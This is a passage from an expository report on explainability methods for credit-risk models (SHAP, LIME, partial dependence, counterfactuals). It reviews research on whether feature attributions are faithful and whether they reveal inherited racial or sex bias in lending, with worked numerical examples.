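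Shapley values are one way to divide the 17 points among the features. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. A feature's share is the change in the expected prediction when we learn that feature's value, averaged over every order in which we could learn the features' values.

1. Before we know anything about the applicant, the expected prediction is 13%.
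2. If we first learn that she has a late payment, it rises to 19%, the average of 8% and 30%. Learning about her card use then raises it to 30%. The late payment has contributed six points and the card use 11.
3. If we learn about her card use first, the prediction rises to 20%, and then the late payment raises it to 30%. The card use has contributed seven points and the late payment ten.
4. Averaging the two orders gives eight points for the late payment and nine for the card use, which add up to 17.

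With d features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that does not include j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value v(S) is the expected prediction when we know only the features in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j.

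*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to machine learning. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: they add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every combination of other features.

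Their proof applies only after someone has chosen how to calculate v(S), as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that different choices give very different results, and argues that this makes the claim of uniqueness meaningless. One option is to compare the applicant with a single reference person instead of the average. If that person has low card use and no late payment, the model scores them at 4%, which leaves 26 points to divide. The late payment now gets 12 and the card use 14. Both sets of numbers are correct, but readers can't interpret them without knowing which comparison was used.

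Calculating the attributions exactly requires v(S) for every possible set of features. Two features form four sets, but the 652 features in FinRegLab's XGBoost model form more than 10^196. For tree models, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to avoid evaluating every set. For other models, Kernel SHAP evaluates a sample of the sets and estimates the attributions with a weighted regression.

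The calculation is much easier for a linear model if we treat the features as independent:

φ_j = w_j × (x_j − average x_j)

where w_j is the feature's coefficient. Suppose the average applicant uses 30% of her limits and has 0.5 late payments and one recent application. The hypothetical credit card applicant's attributions, in log-odds, are then 0.75 for using 80% of her limits, 0.3 for her one late payment and 0.4 for her three applications. The late payment gets less than the applications even though its coefficient is three times as large, because she is closer to the average on late payments.

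*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) notes that SHAP divides a prediction among the input features whether or not the prediction is right. If the model has learned from biased labels, SHAP divides the biased score just as precisely.

### LIME, permutation importance, partial dependence and counterfactuals

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", finds the simple formula that best imitates a model for people similar to one applicant. It creates altered copies of her file, runs the model on each and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. Then it fits a simple model g to the results by minimising

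L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The first term measures how badly g imitates the real model f near the applicant, with π setting the weights. The second penalises complicated formulas.

Only four files are possible for the applicant who scored 30%. Suppose a file that differs from hers in one feature gets a quarter of the weight of her own, and a file that differs in both gets a sixteenth. The best linear formula then adds 16.8 points for a late payment and 18.8 for high card use. If all four files get equal weight, the figures are 12 and 14. Someone therefore has to choose how much weight to give files that differ from hers, and according to the textbook chapter, there is no standard choice.

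LIME can be useful even without a perfect setting. In *Explainable AI in Credit Risk Management*, Hadji Misheva, Hirsa and colleagues (2021) applied it to an XGBoost model of loans from LendingClub, an online lender. In one case, LIME showed that two of the features pushing the prediction towards repayment were the $18,127.90 the borrower had already paid and the absence of any money recovered after a default. A lender could not know either fact when deciding whether to grant the loan. Such features probably help explain why the model was 99.7% accurate on the test data.

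Permutation importance is a global method that measures how much accuracy a model loses if we shuffle one feature's values among applicants and leave everything else unchanged. If default rates match the predictions in the table above, the model has an AUC of 0.72. Shuffling late payments lowers it to 0.65, and shuffling card use lowers it to 0.57. These figures describe only the existing model. If a lender dropped card use and trained a new model, the AUC would be 0.63, because the new model would make better use of late payments. Permutation importance also does not measure group disparities, since a feature can be essential for accuracy and have the same distribution in every group.

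Partial dependence shows what the average prediction would be if every applicant had a particular value of a feature:

PD_j(v) = (1/n) × Σ_i f(v, the other features of applicant i)

In the example, the average prediction would be 7% if nobody had a late payment and 19% if everyone did. The 12-point difference is an average, and a late payment adds four points for some people and 20 for others. Plotting a separate line for each applicant, known as an individual conditional expectation curve, would show this variation. Partial dependence is also unreliable when features are correlated. For example, to calculate the effect of a 30-year credit history, the method assigns one to every applicant, including 22-year-olds, who could not have one.

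A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to an applicant's data that would reverse the decision. If the lender refuses anyone who scores above 15%, either of two changes would have qualified the applicant who scored 30%. She would have scored 10% without the late payment, or 8% with low card use. Which change is smaller depends on how the method compares a late payment with a reduction in card use, and the smaller change may not be the easier one for her to make.

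Counterfactual explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactual fairness. Methods that produce these explanations change the inputs and run the model again. If race is not an input, changing only an applicant's race can't affect the result. Counterfactual fairness also depends on how the rest of her file would have differed if her race had been different, which we can't learn from the model.

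### Dividing a gap between groups

Because SHAP values add up to each applicant's score, their averages add up to each group's average score. The starting point, the average prediction, is the same for everyone and cancels out. Therefore

average score of G − average score of H = Σ_j (average φ_j in G − average φ_j in H)

Suppose the lender in the credit card example receives applications from groups G and H, with these averages:

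| Feature | Coefficient | Average in G | Average in H | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of limits used | 1.5 | 50% | 35% | 0.225 |
| Late payments | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.240 |
| Recent applications | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.040 |
| Total | | | | 0.425 |

The average log-odds of default are 0.425 higher for G. Late payments and card use account for similar amounts of the gap, and recent applications slightly reduce it. This breakdown exactly describes how the model's scores differ, but it does not explain why members of G have more late payments, whether the records are accurate or whether the lender should use them.

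SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a guide in the software's documentation, uses simulated credit data in which men and women are equally likely to default. When the simulation understates women's incomes, women get higher risk scores, and SHAP correctly attributes the difference to reported income. It would do the same if women really did earn less, so the lender can't determine from this result alone whether the income records need correcting.

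Biased labels are harder to trace. In another run, the simulation fails to record some of the women's defaults. This creates no gap at first, because none of the features is related to sex. When the guide adds a score for purchases from a fictional brand that more women than men buy, the model uses it to reproduce the error in the labels, and SHAP assigns the resulting gap to the purchases. The purchase data are accurate, so a lender that checked them for mistakes would find none.

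The decomposition can still reveal errors that the total conceals. When the simulation also understates women's job histories, the two errors roughly cancel, so men and women have about the same average score, but the individual contributions show both errors. To separate them, the guide adds sex as an input to the model. The part of the gap attributed to purchases moves to sex, which suggests that it came from the labels, while the part attributed to job history stays there. This works because the simulation rules out any real difference in default between men and women. In actual lending data, sex or race could also pick up the effect of something that matters for repayment but is missing from the file, such as savings.

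Features can also affect one another. If low wages lead people to use more of their card limits, part of the contribution attributed to card use is an effect of wages. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes a method that divides a gap among causal paths instead of features. This would be more informative, but someone would first have to work out what causes what.

The sum also concerns average scores, which can be equal across groups even when approval rates differ. A lender can apply SHAP to approval decisions instead, but the contributions then depend on the cutoff. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) extends the approach to other fairness criteria. Its method tests whether a criterion holds and divides any violation among the features.

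All these calculations require running the model on altered data, but an outside auditor may have only a list of applicants and decisions. For such cases, *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) proposes measuring each feature's potential contribution to the disparity from statistical relationships alone.

### Credit for a feature the model never uses

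Suppose two credit bureaus, A and B, each record whether an applicant has a late payment, and their records always agree. A model uses only bureau A's record. It predicts a 15% risk for people with a late payment and 5% for everyone else. Half of applicants have one, so the average is 10%. An applicant with a late payment scores five points above average, and there are two ways to divide those points:

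| What we know about the applicant | Expected prediction, interventional version | Expected prediction, observational version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% |
| Bureau A's record only | 15% | 15% |
| Bureau B's record only | 10% | 15% |
| Both records | 15% | 15% |
| Credit for bureau A's record | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| Credit for bureau B's record | 0 points | 2.5 points |

The interventional version sets the known features to the applicant's values and draws the others from the whole population, as if they were unrelated to the known ones. Setting bureau B's record has no effect on the model's prediction, so the record gets no credit. The observational version draws the other features only from people who match the applicant on the known ones. Anyone with a late payment at bureau B also has one at bureau A, so the expected prediction rises to 15% as soon as we learn either record.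 Whichever record we learn first gets all five points, and averaging the two orders splits the credit equally.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue for the interventional version. They treat the inputs as causes of the output and ask what would happen if someone changed them. Causal relations in the outside world don't matter here, because the question is only how the software behaves. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP observationally but suggested approximating it by treating the features as independent, which produces the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues think this approximation is the right quantity to compute.

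Sundararajan and Najmi warn that the observational version could mislead a fairness audit by giving a large attribution to a feature the model does not use. An auditor checking for that feature could then wrongly believe that the model depends on it. They also found that the results can be very sensitive to small changes in the data. If no two applicants have exactly the same income, debt or length of credit history, knowing any one of these identifies the applicant, and every feature gets the same attribution. Analysts avoid this by grouping similar applicants, but the attributions then depend on how they define "similar".

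The interventional version has a different weakness. Calculating its attributions requires running the model on people who could not exist, such as someone with a late payment at bureau A and none at bureau B. The training data contains no such cases, so the model's predictions for them may be arbitrary. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes both weaknesses as serious.

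Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the interventional and observational versions depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub data and set each applicant's features to the average one after another, starting with the highest-ranked. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the observational ranking gives credit to features that have little effect on the model. They then tried to identify which 40 of 1,000 candidate genes determined a simulated response to a cancer drug, and the observational version found more of them. When several genes carry similar information, a model may use one and ignore the rest, so a researcher interested in biology has good reason to consider them all.

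The two versions answer different questions, so neither is simply wrong. The interventional version measures which features the model responds to, while the observational version measures what can be inferred from each feature about the model's output. Sometimes an analyst can avoid the choice by treating correlated features as a single group, as *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* suggests. As a group, the two bureau records get five points under either version.

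However, the choice makes a large difference for a protected characteristic. If race is not an input, its interventional attribution is zero by definition, however strong its proxies are. In the earlier postcode example, someone from group G who lived in postcode 1 scored 1.8 points above average. The interventional version attributes all 1.8 points to the postcode, while the observational version attributes 1.26 to the postcode and 0.54 to group membership.

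In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) saw the first effect in an experiment with census data. Their model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. When they retrained it so that sex no longer influenced the output, the attribution for sex fell to zero, but the gap between men and women in the average predicted probability only fell from 0.193 to 0.184. The model now relied more on marital status and family relationship. Someone who looked only at the attribution for sex would have missed the remaining gap.

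Chen and colleagues suggest using the observational version to detect this kind of hidden dependence. It can, but a positive attribution is weak evidence that the model has used something as a substitute for race. If postcode 1 is riskier because a factory closed there, and group membership makes no difference to risk, group membership still gets 0.54 points. This is because the attribution depends only on the model's scores and on who lives where, which are the same whether or not postcode is acting as a substitute for race.

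### Should lenders use readable models instead?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build readable models for important decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, she reasons, we could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

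An explanation can also match a model's predictions while using different features from the model. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race, so a formula based on race could imitate the model fairly well and suggest that the model treats people as dangerous because they are black, even though race is not one of its inputs. She believes ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS using a regression that included race.

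These arguments are strongest against methods such as LIME that build a substitute for the model. SHAP values are not meant to replace the model, and they add up to the prediction exactly, but they still leave a lot out. Many different models would give eight points to a late payment and nine to high card use, so a reader cannot tell from these numbers that the late payment added 20 points for someone whose card use was already high. It is also hard to check whether an explanation is accurate. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

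Rudin also claims that readable models usually lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features, as credit files do. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved performance more than the choice of algorithm did. She suggests prohibiting opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well, or at least requiring companies to report how well readable alternatives perform. She accepts that readable models can take more expertise and computing time to build.

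Baesens and colleagues note that readable credit models often lose little accuracy. Complex models are usually defended as more accurate, and XGBoost did beat logistic regression in FinRegLab's tests, but logistic regression is not the best readable model available. Chen, Lin and colleagues believe their additive model shows that opaque models may be unnecessary for credit risk. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a study of heart disease screening, reports an AUC of 0.843 for both an explainable boosting machine and XGBoost.

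Their own comparison of 33 methods on 14 sets of default data gives some support to the other side. Large neural networks pretrained on many other tables, mostly synthetic, had the best average results. These networks predict directly from a lender's records without fitting a new formula, which makes them even harder to read than boosted trees. Their advantage was greatest with few records or very few defaults. A lender with plenty of data probably loses little predictive performance by choosing a modern readable model, though it should test this on its own applicants.

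A model's size also affects how well people can understand it. Rudin notes that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. An additive model with 652 curves would be readable in principle, but few people would understand how it worked as a whole.

A more serious difficulty for detecting inherited bias is that readable models can contain proxies too, as the postcode model did. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, show that even a short linear formula can contain a proxy that is invisible in its individual coefficients. They look for a component

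P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

where the βs are the model's coefficients and the αs select some or all of each term. P counts as a proxy if its squared correlation with the protected characteristic and its share of the variation in the model's output both exceed chosen thresholds. Suppose two terms each have a squared correlation of only 0.2 with group membership, but the rest of the variation in one exactly offsets the rest in the other. Their sum is then perfectly correlated with group.

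Rudin is probably right that people can detect and debate bias more easily in a readable model, but they need data on group membership as well as the model's formula. Yeom and colleagues' method also lets a reviewer exempt a feature that has a legitimate business purpose and then search again. In one of their two law enforcement datasets, exempting one feature left only much weaker proxies, so most of the problem depended on whether using that feature was justified.

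## Whether explanations reveal inherited bias

The hope that explaining a credit model will show whether it has inherited discrimination from its training data depends on three premises:

1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model behaves.
2. It names the features that carry the disparity between groups.
3. Someone who reads it can tell whether the disparity is unjust.

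The second premise has the most evidence behind it, and the third has the least.

### The case for algorithms over people

A woman who suspects that a loan officer refused her because of her sex has little evidence to examine. The officer may lie, or may sincerely give a reason that didn't influence the decision. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. An investigator can study how developers built the algorithm and run it again with one fact about the applicant changed, which isn't possible with a person.

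"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" distinguishes between two algorithms. The "trainer" searches past cases for the formula that best predicts some outcome, and the "screener" is the resulting formula, which scores new applicants. Someone must first choose which outcome the trainer predicts, which cases it learns from and which inputs it uses. An investigator can then ask how much of a disparity comes from each choice, and how much reflects differences between groups that existed before anyone applied.

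Suppose a lender trains its model to predict how much profit each customer will bring, and women's approval rates fall. An investigator with the same data could train the same algorithm to predict default instead, then compare the two sets of approvals to measure the effect of choosing profit as the target. This test isn't possible with a human loan officer, because she can't be retrained to show what she would have decided with a different goal.

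Kleinberg and colleagues' argument holds only if companies store the training data and the other components of the algorithm, and investigators can examine and experiment with them. They warn that without these safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. They also accept that past discrimination may have biased the data.

Kleinberg and colleagues make a strong argument for keeping records and testing models, but it gives much less support to post hoc explanation. They think nobody can work out what an algorithm will do by reading its code, and that the way to find out is to run it. A lender that hands over a list of important features, but neither the model nor the data, supplies little of what their argument requires.

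### Is the explanation faithful to the model?

SHAP values add up exactly to a model's prediction, which can make them look like a full account of it. But two models can give an applicant the same SHAP values and respond in opposite ways to a change in her file. Suppose two models each use a single feature, the share of card limits in use, and a fifth of applicants fall into each column below:

| Share of limits used | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
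|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk predicted by model A | 3% | 8% | 13% | 18% | 23% |
| Risk predicted by model B | 5% | 8% | 23% | 18% | 11% |

The average predicted risk is 13% in both models. For an applicant who uses 70% of her credit limits, the predicted risk is 18% in both, so SHAP attributes five percentage points to her card use in each model. If she pays down her cards to 50% of her limits, her predicted risk falls to 13% in model A but rises to 23% in model B.

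Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that the problem affects every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model is just a sum of separate contributions from each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would have got on its own.

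Take any number that a feature's attribution could be, and any way that the prediction could respond to moderate changes in that feature. If the lender's type of model is flexible enough, some model of that type has both. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore cannot tell whether raising the feature would raise the prediction, lower it or do nothing. Suppose she has a rule for guessing from attributions whether a model is of a rising or a falling kind. Let specificity be the lowest probability, across all the rising models, that her rule gets the answer right, and let sensitivity be the equivalent for the falling ones. Then

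specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss gets 0.5 on each, so in the worst case her rule is no better than guessing.

The theorem has exceptions. Attributions do identify how linear models behave, and a model's slope at the applicant's own file reliably shows the effect of very small changes. The theorem's conditions fit neural networks best. Boosted trees predict in steps and do not strictly meet them, although model B could easily be a boosted tree. A lender can also rule out model B in advance by requiring that higher card use never lowers the predicted risk.

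A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each, moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the attributions had indicated the effect. SHAP performed about as well as random guessing. On simple tables, LIME and other methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the applicant could do better. The researchers recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, to learn what paying down a card would do, a lender can enter several lower balances and see the score for each.

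SHAP's breakdown of a group gap remains a correct description of the scores despite the theorem. For example, it may attribute two points of the difference between two groups' average scores to card use. But the lender cannot infer from this how the gap would change if people's card use changed.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes very simple functions, with just one group of correlated features, that no attribution to individual features can capture. It finds that attributing the prediction to whole groups of features can work where individual attributions fail.

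Tests of faithfulness can also disagree. Shanklin and colleagues compare measures including sufficiency, which tests whether the prediction holds when the model is given only the features named in the explanation, and comprehensiveness, which measures how far the prediction falls when those features are removed. Suppose a model assigns a 5% risk to a clean file, adds 20 percentage points for a late payment on a card, a mortgage or both, and adds five points for high card use. An applicant with all three problems scores 30%.

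An explanation that names her late card payment does well on sufficiency, because that alone produces a score of 25%. It does badly on comprehensiveness, because without it the late mortgage payment still keeps her score at 30%. An explanation that names her high card use does worse on sufficiency, since card use alone produces a score of only 10%, but better on comprehensiveness, since removing it lowers the score to 25%. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test needs to be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation. For someone looking for inherited bias, the relevant test is whether the named features are related to the gap between groups.

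### Do the tools find the features behind a disparity?

The FinRegLab study ran that test on real credit files. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, knew of no other public, independent evaluation of explanation tools in the context of lending regulation. Seven technology companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The published results do not identify which company produced which answer. The researchers added their own versions of open-source tools, including SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures supported the project.

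The data came from a credit bureau's records of a representative sample of Americans between 2009 and 2017. Besides the logistic regression, XGBoost model and large neural network, the team built a small neural network with the same 44 features as the logistic regression. Four of the companies contributed six more models. The team compared Black and Hispanic applicants with non-Hispanic white ones.

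Blattner and Spiess acknowledge the study's limits. It lacked a lender's usual review, as noted earlier, and the credit bureau required them to hide the names of some features, which made it harder for the companies to use their knowledge of lending. Most importantly, nobody knows the true causes of default or disparity in real data, so the study can show that one tool did better than another, or better than chance, but not that a tool found the right answer.

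Each participant had to name the ten features most responsible for each model's racial disparity. Six companies did so, some of them in two ways, and the team contributed three open-source answers. The methods fell into three groups:

- **Six used SHAP.** Some looked for features that were important both for predicting default and for predicting race. Others compared the average SHAP value of each feature between the two groups, as in the breakdown of a gap described earlier.
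- **Two used LIME or permutation importance.** They measured each feature's correlation with race and its importance to the model.
- **Three used no measure of importance.** One looked for the features that best predicted race, whether or not the credit model relied on them. The other two removed or replaced a feature's extreme values and checked whether the disparity shrank.

To test an answer, the team changed the mix of applicants until the named feature had the same distribution in both groups. If the named feature was bankruptcy, they sampled more of the white applicants who had been bankrupt, until bankruptcies were equally common among white and minority applicants. They then recalculated the adverse impact ratio (AIR), assuming a lender refused anyone whose predicted risk was above 10%. As a benchmark, they did the same with randomly chosen features.

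| Type of tool | One feature: beat random choice | One feature: average rise in AIR | Top three features: beat random choice | Top three features: average rise in AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 98% | 0.17 | 83% | 0.28 |
| LIME or permutation importance | 88% | 0.17 | 94% | 0.30 |
| No measure of importance | 19% | 0.06 | 38% | 0.18 |

Tools that measured importance did far better, which makes sense because a feature cannot affect a model's disparity if the model hardly uses it, even if the feature closely tracks race. The choice between SHAP and another measure seems to have mattered much less. The second group has only two tools, so the differences between the first two rows are weak evidence.

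The tools beat random selection by more in the complex model than in the simple one. In the XGBoost model, equalising a single feature named by a tool raised the AIR by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.04 for a random feature. In the logistic regression the figures were 0.18 and 0.14, so a random feature did nearly as well, partly because a model with only 44 features has few unimportant ones to pick.

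The high-scoring tools also tended to agree with each other. Pairs of them shared about eight of their ten features for the simple models and almost six for the complex ones. When the team counted closely related features as the same, the overlap rose by one or two features. The weakest tools shared almost no features with any other tool, including each other.

### Why changing one feature does less

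A second test gave much weaker results. This time the team kept the mix of applicants the same and edited only the ten named features in their files, in the direction that should have helped minority applicants. For the XGBoost model, 68% of the answers reduced the standardized mean difference between the groups' scores, but the average reduction was small, from 0.57 to 0.51. Only 4% of the answers improved the AIR.

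An example shows why the two tests differ. Suppose 40% of group G and 10% of group H have been bankrupt. In both groups, 90% of people who have been bankrupt have high card use, compared with 20% of everyone else. A model starts each score at 4%, adds three percentage points for a bankruptcy and adds ten for high card use. The average score is 10% for G and 7% for H.

If we sample more of H's bankrupt members until they make up 40% of the group, H's average score also rises to 10% and the gap disappears, because the added members also have high card use. If we instead delete every bankruptcy from the files and change nothing else, the averages fall to 8.8% and 6.7%. Most of the gap remains because the model still uses card use, which tends to be high among people who have gone bankrupt.

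Editing files is also harder with complex models. Increasing a feature may lower the predicted risk for one applicant and raise it for another, so there may be no single direction of change that helps everyone in a group.

Blattner and Spiess therefore warn against reading a "driver" as an input that produces the disparity by itself. In the example, bankruptcy is a good label for the kind of applicant who gets a high score and is more common in G, but it directly accounts for less than a third of the gap. The second premise holds if "the features that carry the disparity" means features that point to the right group of related facts, but it is much weaker if the phrase means a short list of inputs a lender could change to solve the problem.

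### Why a Bank of England simulation reached a gloomier verdict

In June 2026 two Bank of England staff members, Cickovic and Serafino, published *Explainability in machine learning*, a simulation study that seems to contradict FinRegLab's results. They created two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, so they knew exactly how much each feature mattered. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median of about 0.20, which they regard as typical of credit data.

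They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted model and a neural network on each dataset. They used SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance to rank the features, and compared each ranking with the true weights. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Over 500 repetitions, agreement was close to 1 when the features were independent. When the features were correlated, the median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. Features from the true top three sometimes dropped out of the top ten and were replaced by features with little or no influence.

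The results differ mainly because FinRegLab checked explanations against the trained model's behaviour, while Cickovic and Serafino checked them against the process that generated the data. Suppose only late card payments cause default, but people who pay their cards late usually pay their phone bills late too. A random forest may split on both features. An explanation that names both is then faithful to the forest but wrong about what causes default, so it scores lower in the simulation. In FinRegLab's reweighting test, naming either feature would count as a success, because equalising one between the groups would nearly equalise the other.

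FinRegLab's standard was also easier to meet. A tool passed if the features it chose did better than random ones, whereas a tool in the simulation had to rank the features correctly.

The simulation is weak evidence that the tools misdescribe models, because a bad ranking could mean either that the model learned the wrong weights or that the tool misreported what the model learned. Comparing the ranking with the truth does not show which happened. The simulation is better evidence against moving from "the model relies on this feature" to "this feature is why these people default". People often make this inference, and anyone trying to establish whether a disparity is justified needs it.

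Both teams see promise in reporting the importance of groups of related features, such as all those about missed mortgage payments. Cickovic and Serafino add that forming sensible groups can be a research project in itself when a dataset has hundreds of overlapping features. They consider existing versions of SHAP that account for correlations or causes too computationally demanding and fragile for routine use.

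### Answers that change with the training run or the type of loan

Correlated features cause a further problem when a lender retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if features are correlated and equally useful, no method of ranking them can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

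Suppose a training algorithm can use income and the ratio of debt to income interchangeably. Because of random choices in training, one model relies more on income and another relies more on the ratio, though both predict equally well. A ranking that is faithful to each model puts income first for one and second for the other, so it changes between training runs. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models. The only way to avoid both problems is to report the two features as tied.

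Caraker and colleagues argue that if a proxy for race and a legitimate feature are correlated and similarly important, an audit of a single trained model will rank the proxy higher about half the time. They call the result a coin flip. This is true of the training run but misleading about the audit, because once a lender has chosen a model, that model relies on the proxy to a definite extent, which an audit can report. The greater danger is that a lender could retrain until the proxy drops in the ranking, while the racial disparity stays the same.

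This instability is common but not universal. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than a tenth of the models. In a German credit dataset, an applicant's type of job and whether she had her own telephone changed order in 40% of the models. In LendingClub data, no pair was unstable. Borrowers' ages and the length of their credit histories were closely correlated, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, so their order never changed.

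A fairly small difference in importance can make the ranking of two features stable. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, features with true effects of 1.05 and 0.95 swapped places in almost half of the runs, while features with effects of 1.10 and 0.90 never did. Where the order is unstable, Caraker and colleagues recommend training about 25 models, averaging their SHAP values and reporting close features as tied. FinRegLab also found instability. When one tool analysed pairs of similar models trained on the same data, only four or five of the ten features it named were the same for the simple pair, and about four were the same for the complex pair.

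An average can also hide a problem that affects only some loans. Atif and Giudici describe conflicting findings about models that use federal mortgage data to predict which applications lenders will refuse. In a 2023 paper, distinct from the language-model audit described earlier, Agarwal and co-authors used Shapley values to measure how much several models relied on race. They judged a random forest fairer than a logistic regression. Babaei and co-authors (2025) then divided the applications by loan size. Race seemed to have little influence across the full sample but a great deal among large loans, where both models were unfair.

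An average can hide bias that affects only some loans. Suppose 5% of Black applicants' applications are for large loans, and that race raises the predicted chance of refusal by eight percentage points for those loans and has no effect on the rest. The average effect across all these applications is only 0.4 percentage points.

Atif and Giudici call the two findings somewhat contradictory, but both could be right, since a model can be fairer on average and still unfair to people who want large loans. Lenders should therefore examine separate types of loan as well as the total. But a lender that tests 20 types at the usual 5% significance level should expect one false alarm even when nothing is wrong. And because its own model would normally leave race out, the lender would have to look for differences in scores or in the attributions of other features.

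In their own mortgage analysis, Atif and Giudici removed features one at a time and found that the disparity did not depend on any single one. They concluded that it was associated with group differences throughout the data. In such a case, an accurate ranked list of features can still mislead readers into attributing the disparity to the features at the top.

### Can a reader tell whether a disparity is unjust?

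Suppose every tool attributes most of the gap in scores between groups G and H to card use. The model and its explanation would look the same under at least three different histories. Members of G may have lower incomes and borrow more to get by. Earlier lenders may have given them lower limits than members of H who earned the same, so that the same balance uses up more of the limit. Or the credit bureau may have failed to record some of their cards.

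To tell these histories apart, an investigator would need to compare the limits that lenders gave to people with similar incomes, and to check the bureau's records against card statements. The explanation contains none of this information, but it narrows her search to card limits, which saves her from checking hundreds of other features. Even after she learns which history is true, people may disagree about whether the lender is entitled to use the feature.

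Data on group membership can help, as in Gillis's college example. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race, an algorithm given applicants' race can detect that these students later get better college grades than their letters suggested. But the comparison requires an unbiased outcome, and default records may be biased.

Explanations are better at revealing bias when people have defined it in advance. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied models that detect hate speech in online comments. They measured a prediction's bias by how much it changed when they replaced a word for one group, such as "black", with a word for another. They then tested 16 variants of explanation methods to see whether the importance each gave to the group word predicted the size of this change.

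Several explanation methods were good at finding bias. The most successful either deleted the word naming the group and measured the effect, or used the size of the model's sensitivity to that word and ignored the direction. In one experiment, researchers took 4,000 predictions about comments that mentioned race and used one of the better methods to flag the half that relied most on the group word. Changing the group moved the predicted probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points for the flagged predictions and 0.09 for the others. How faithful a method was on the usual tests did not determine how well it found bias.

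The same explanations were poor at picking the fairest of several models. None of the methods consistently did as well as measuring bias directly by swapping the group words in a sample of comments. The direct test also often needed less computation. Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model to be less biased can also change how importance is distributed among its inputs, so that attributions from different models are no longer comparable.

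These results transfer only partly to credit. The hate-speech models had the group word in their input, so it could be deleted or swapped. A credit model's input normally contains no such word, and information about group membership may be spread across many ordinary features. The study is more relevant to a language model that processes loan applications than to a model built from credit files.

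The third premise also depends on the reader. Wang and colleagues report that signals from explanations can help people who audit predictions for fairness. Their auditors had the definite task of judging whether a prediction depended on a group word. A credit analyst who sees "share of limits used" at the top of a list has a harder task, because the feature has an obvious business purpose whether or not discrimination helped produce its values. Explanations can also be deliberately misleading, so auditors should be wary of relying on one supplied by the company they are investigating.

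### When a language model gives its own reasons

Language models can explain decisions in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a table of attributions. But the model generates these explanations the same way it generates any other text, so they may cite facts it was never given, as in the mortgage audit described earlier, or leave out what changed the decision.

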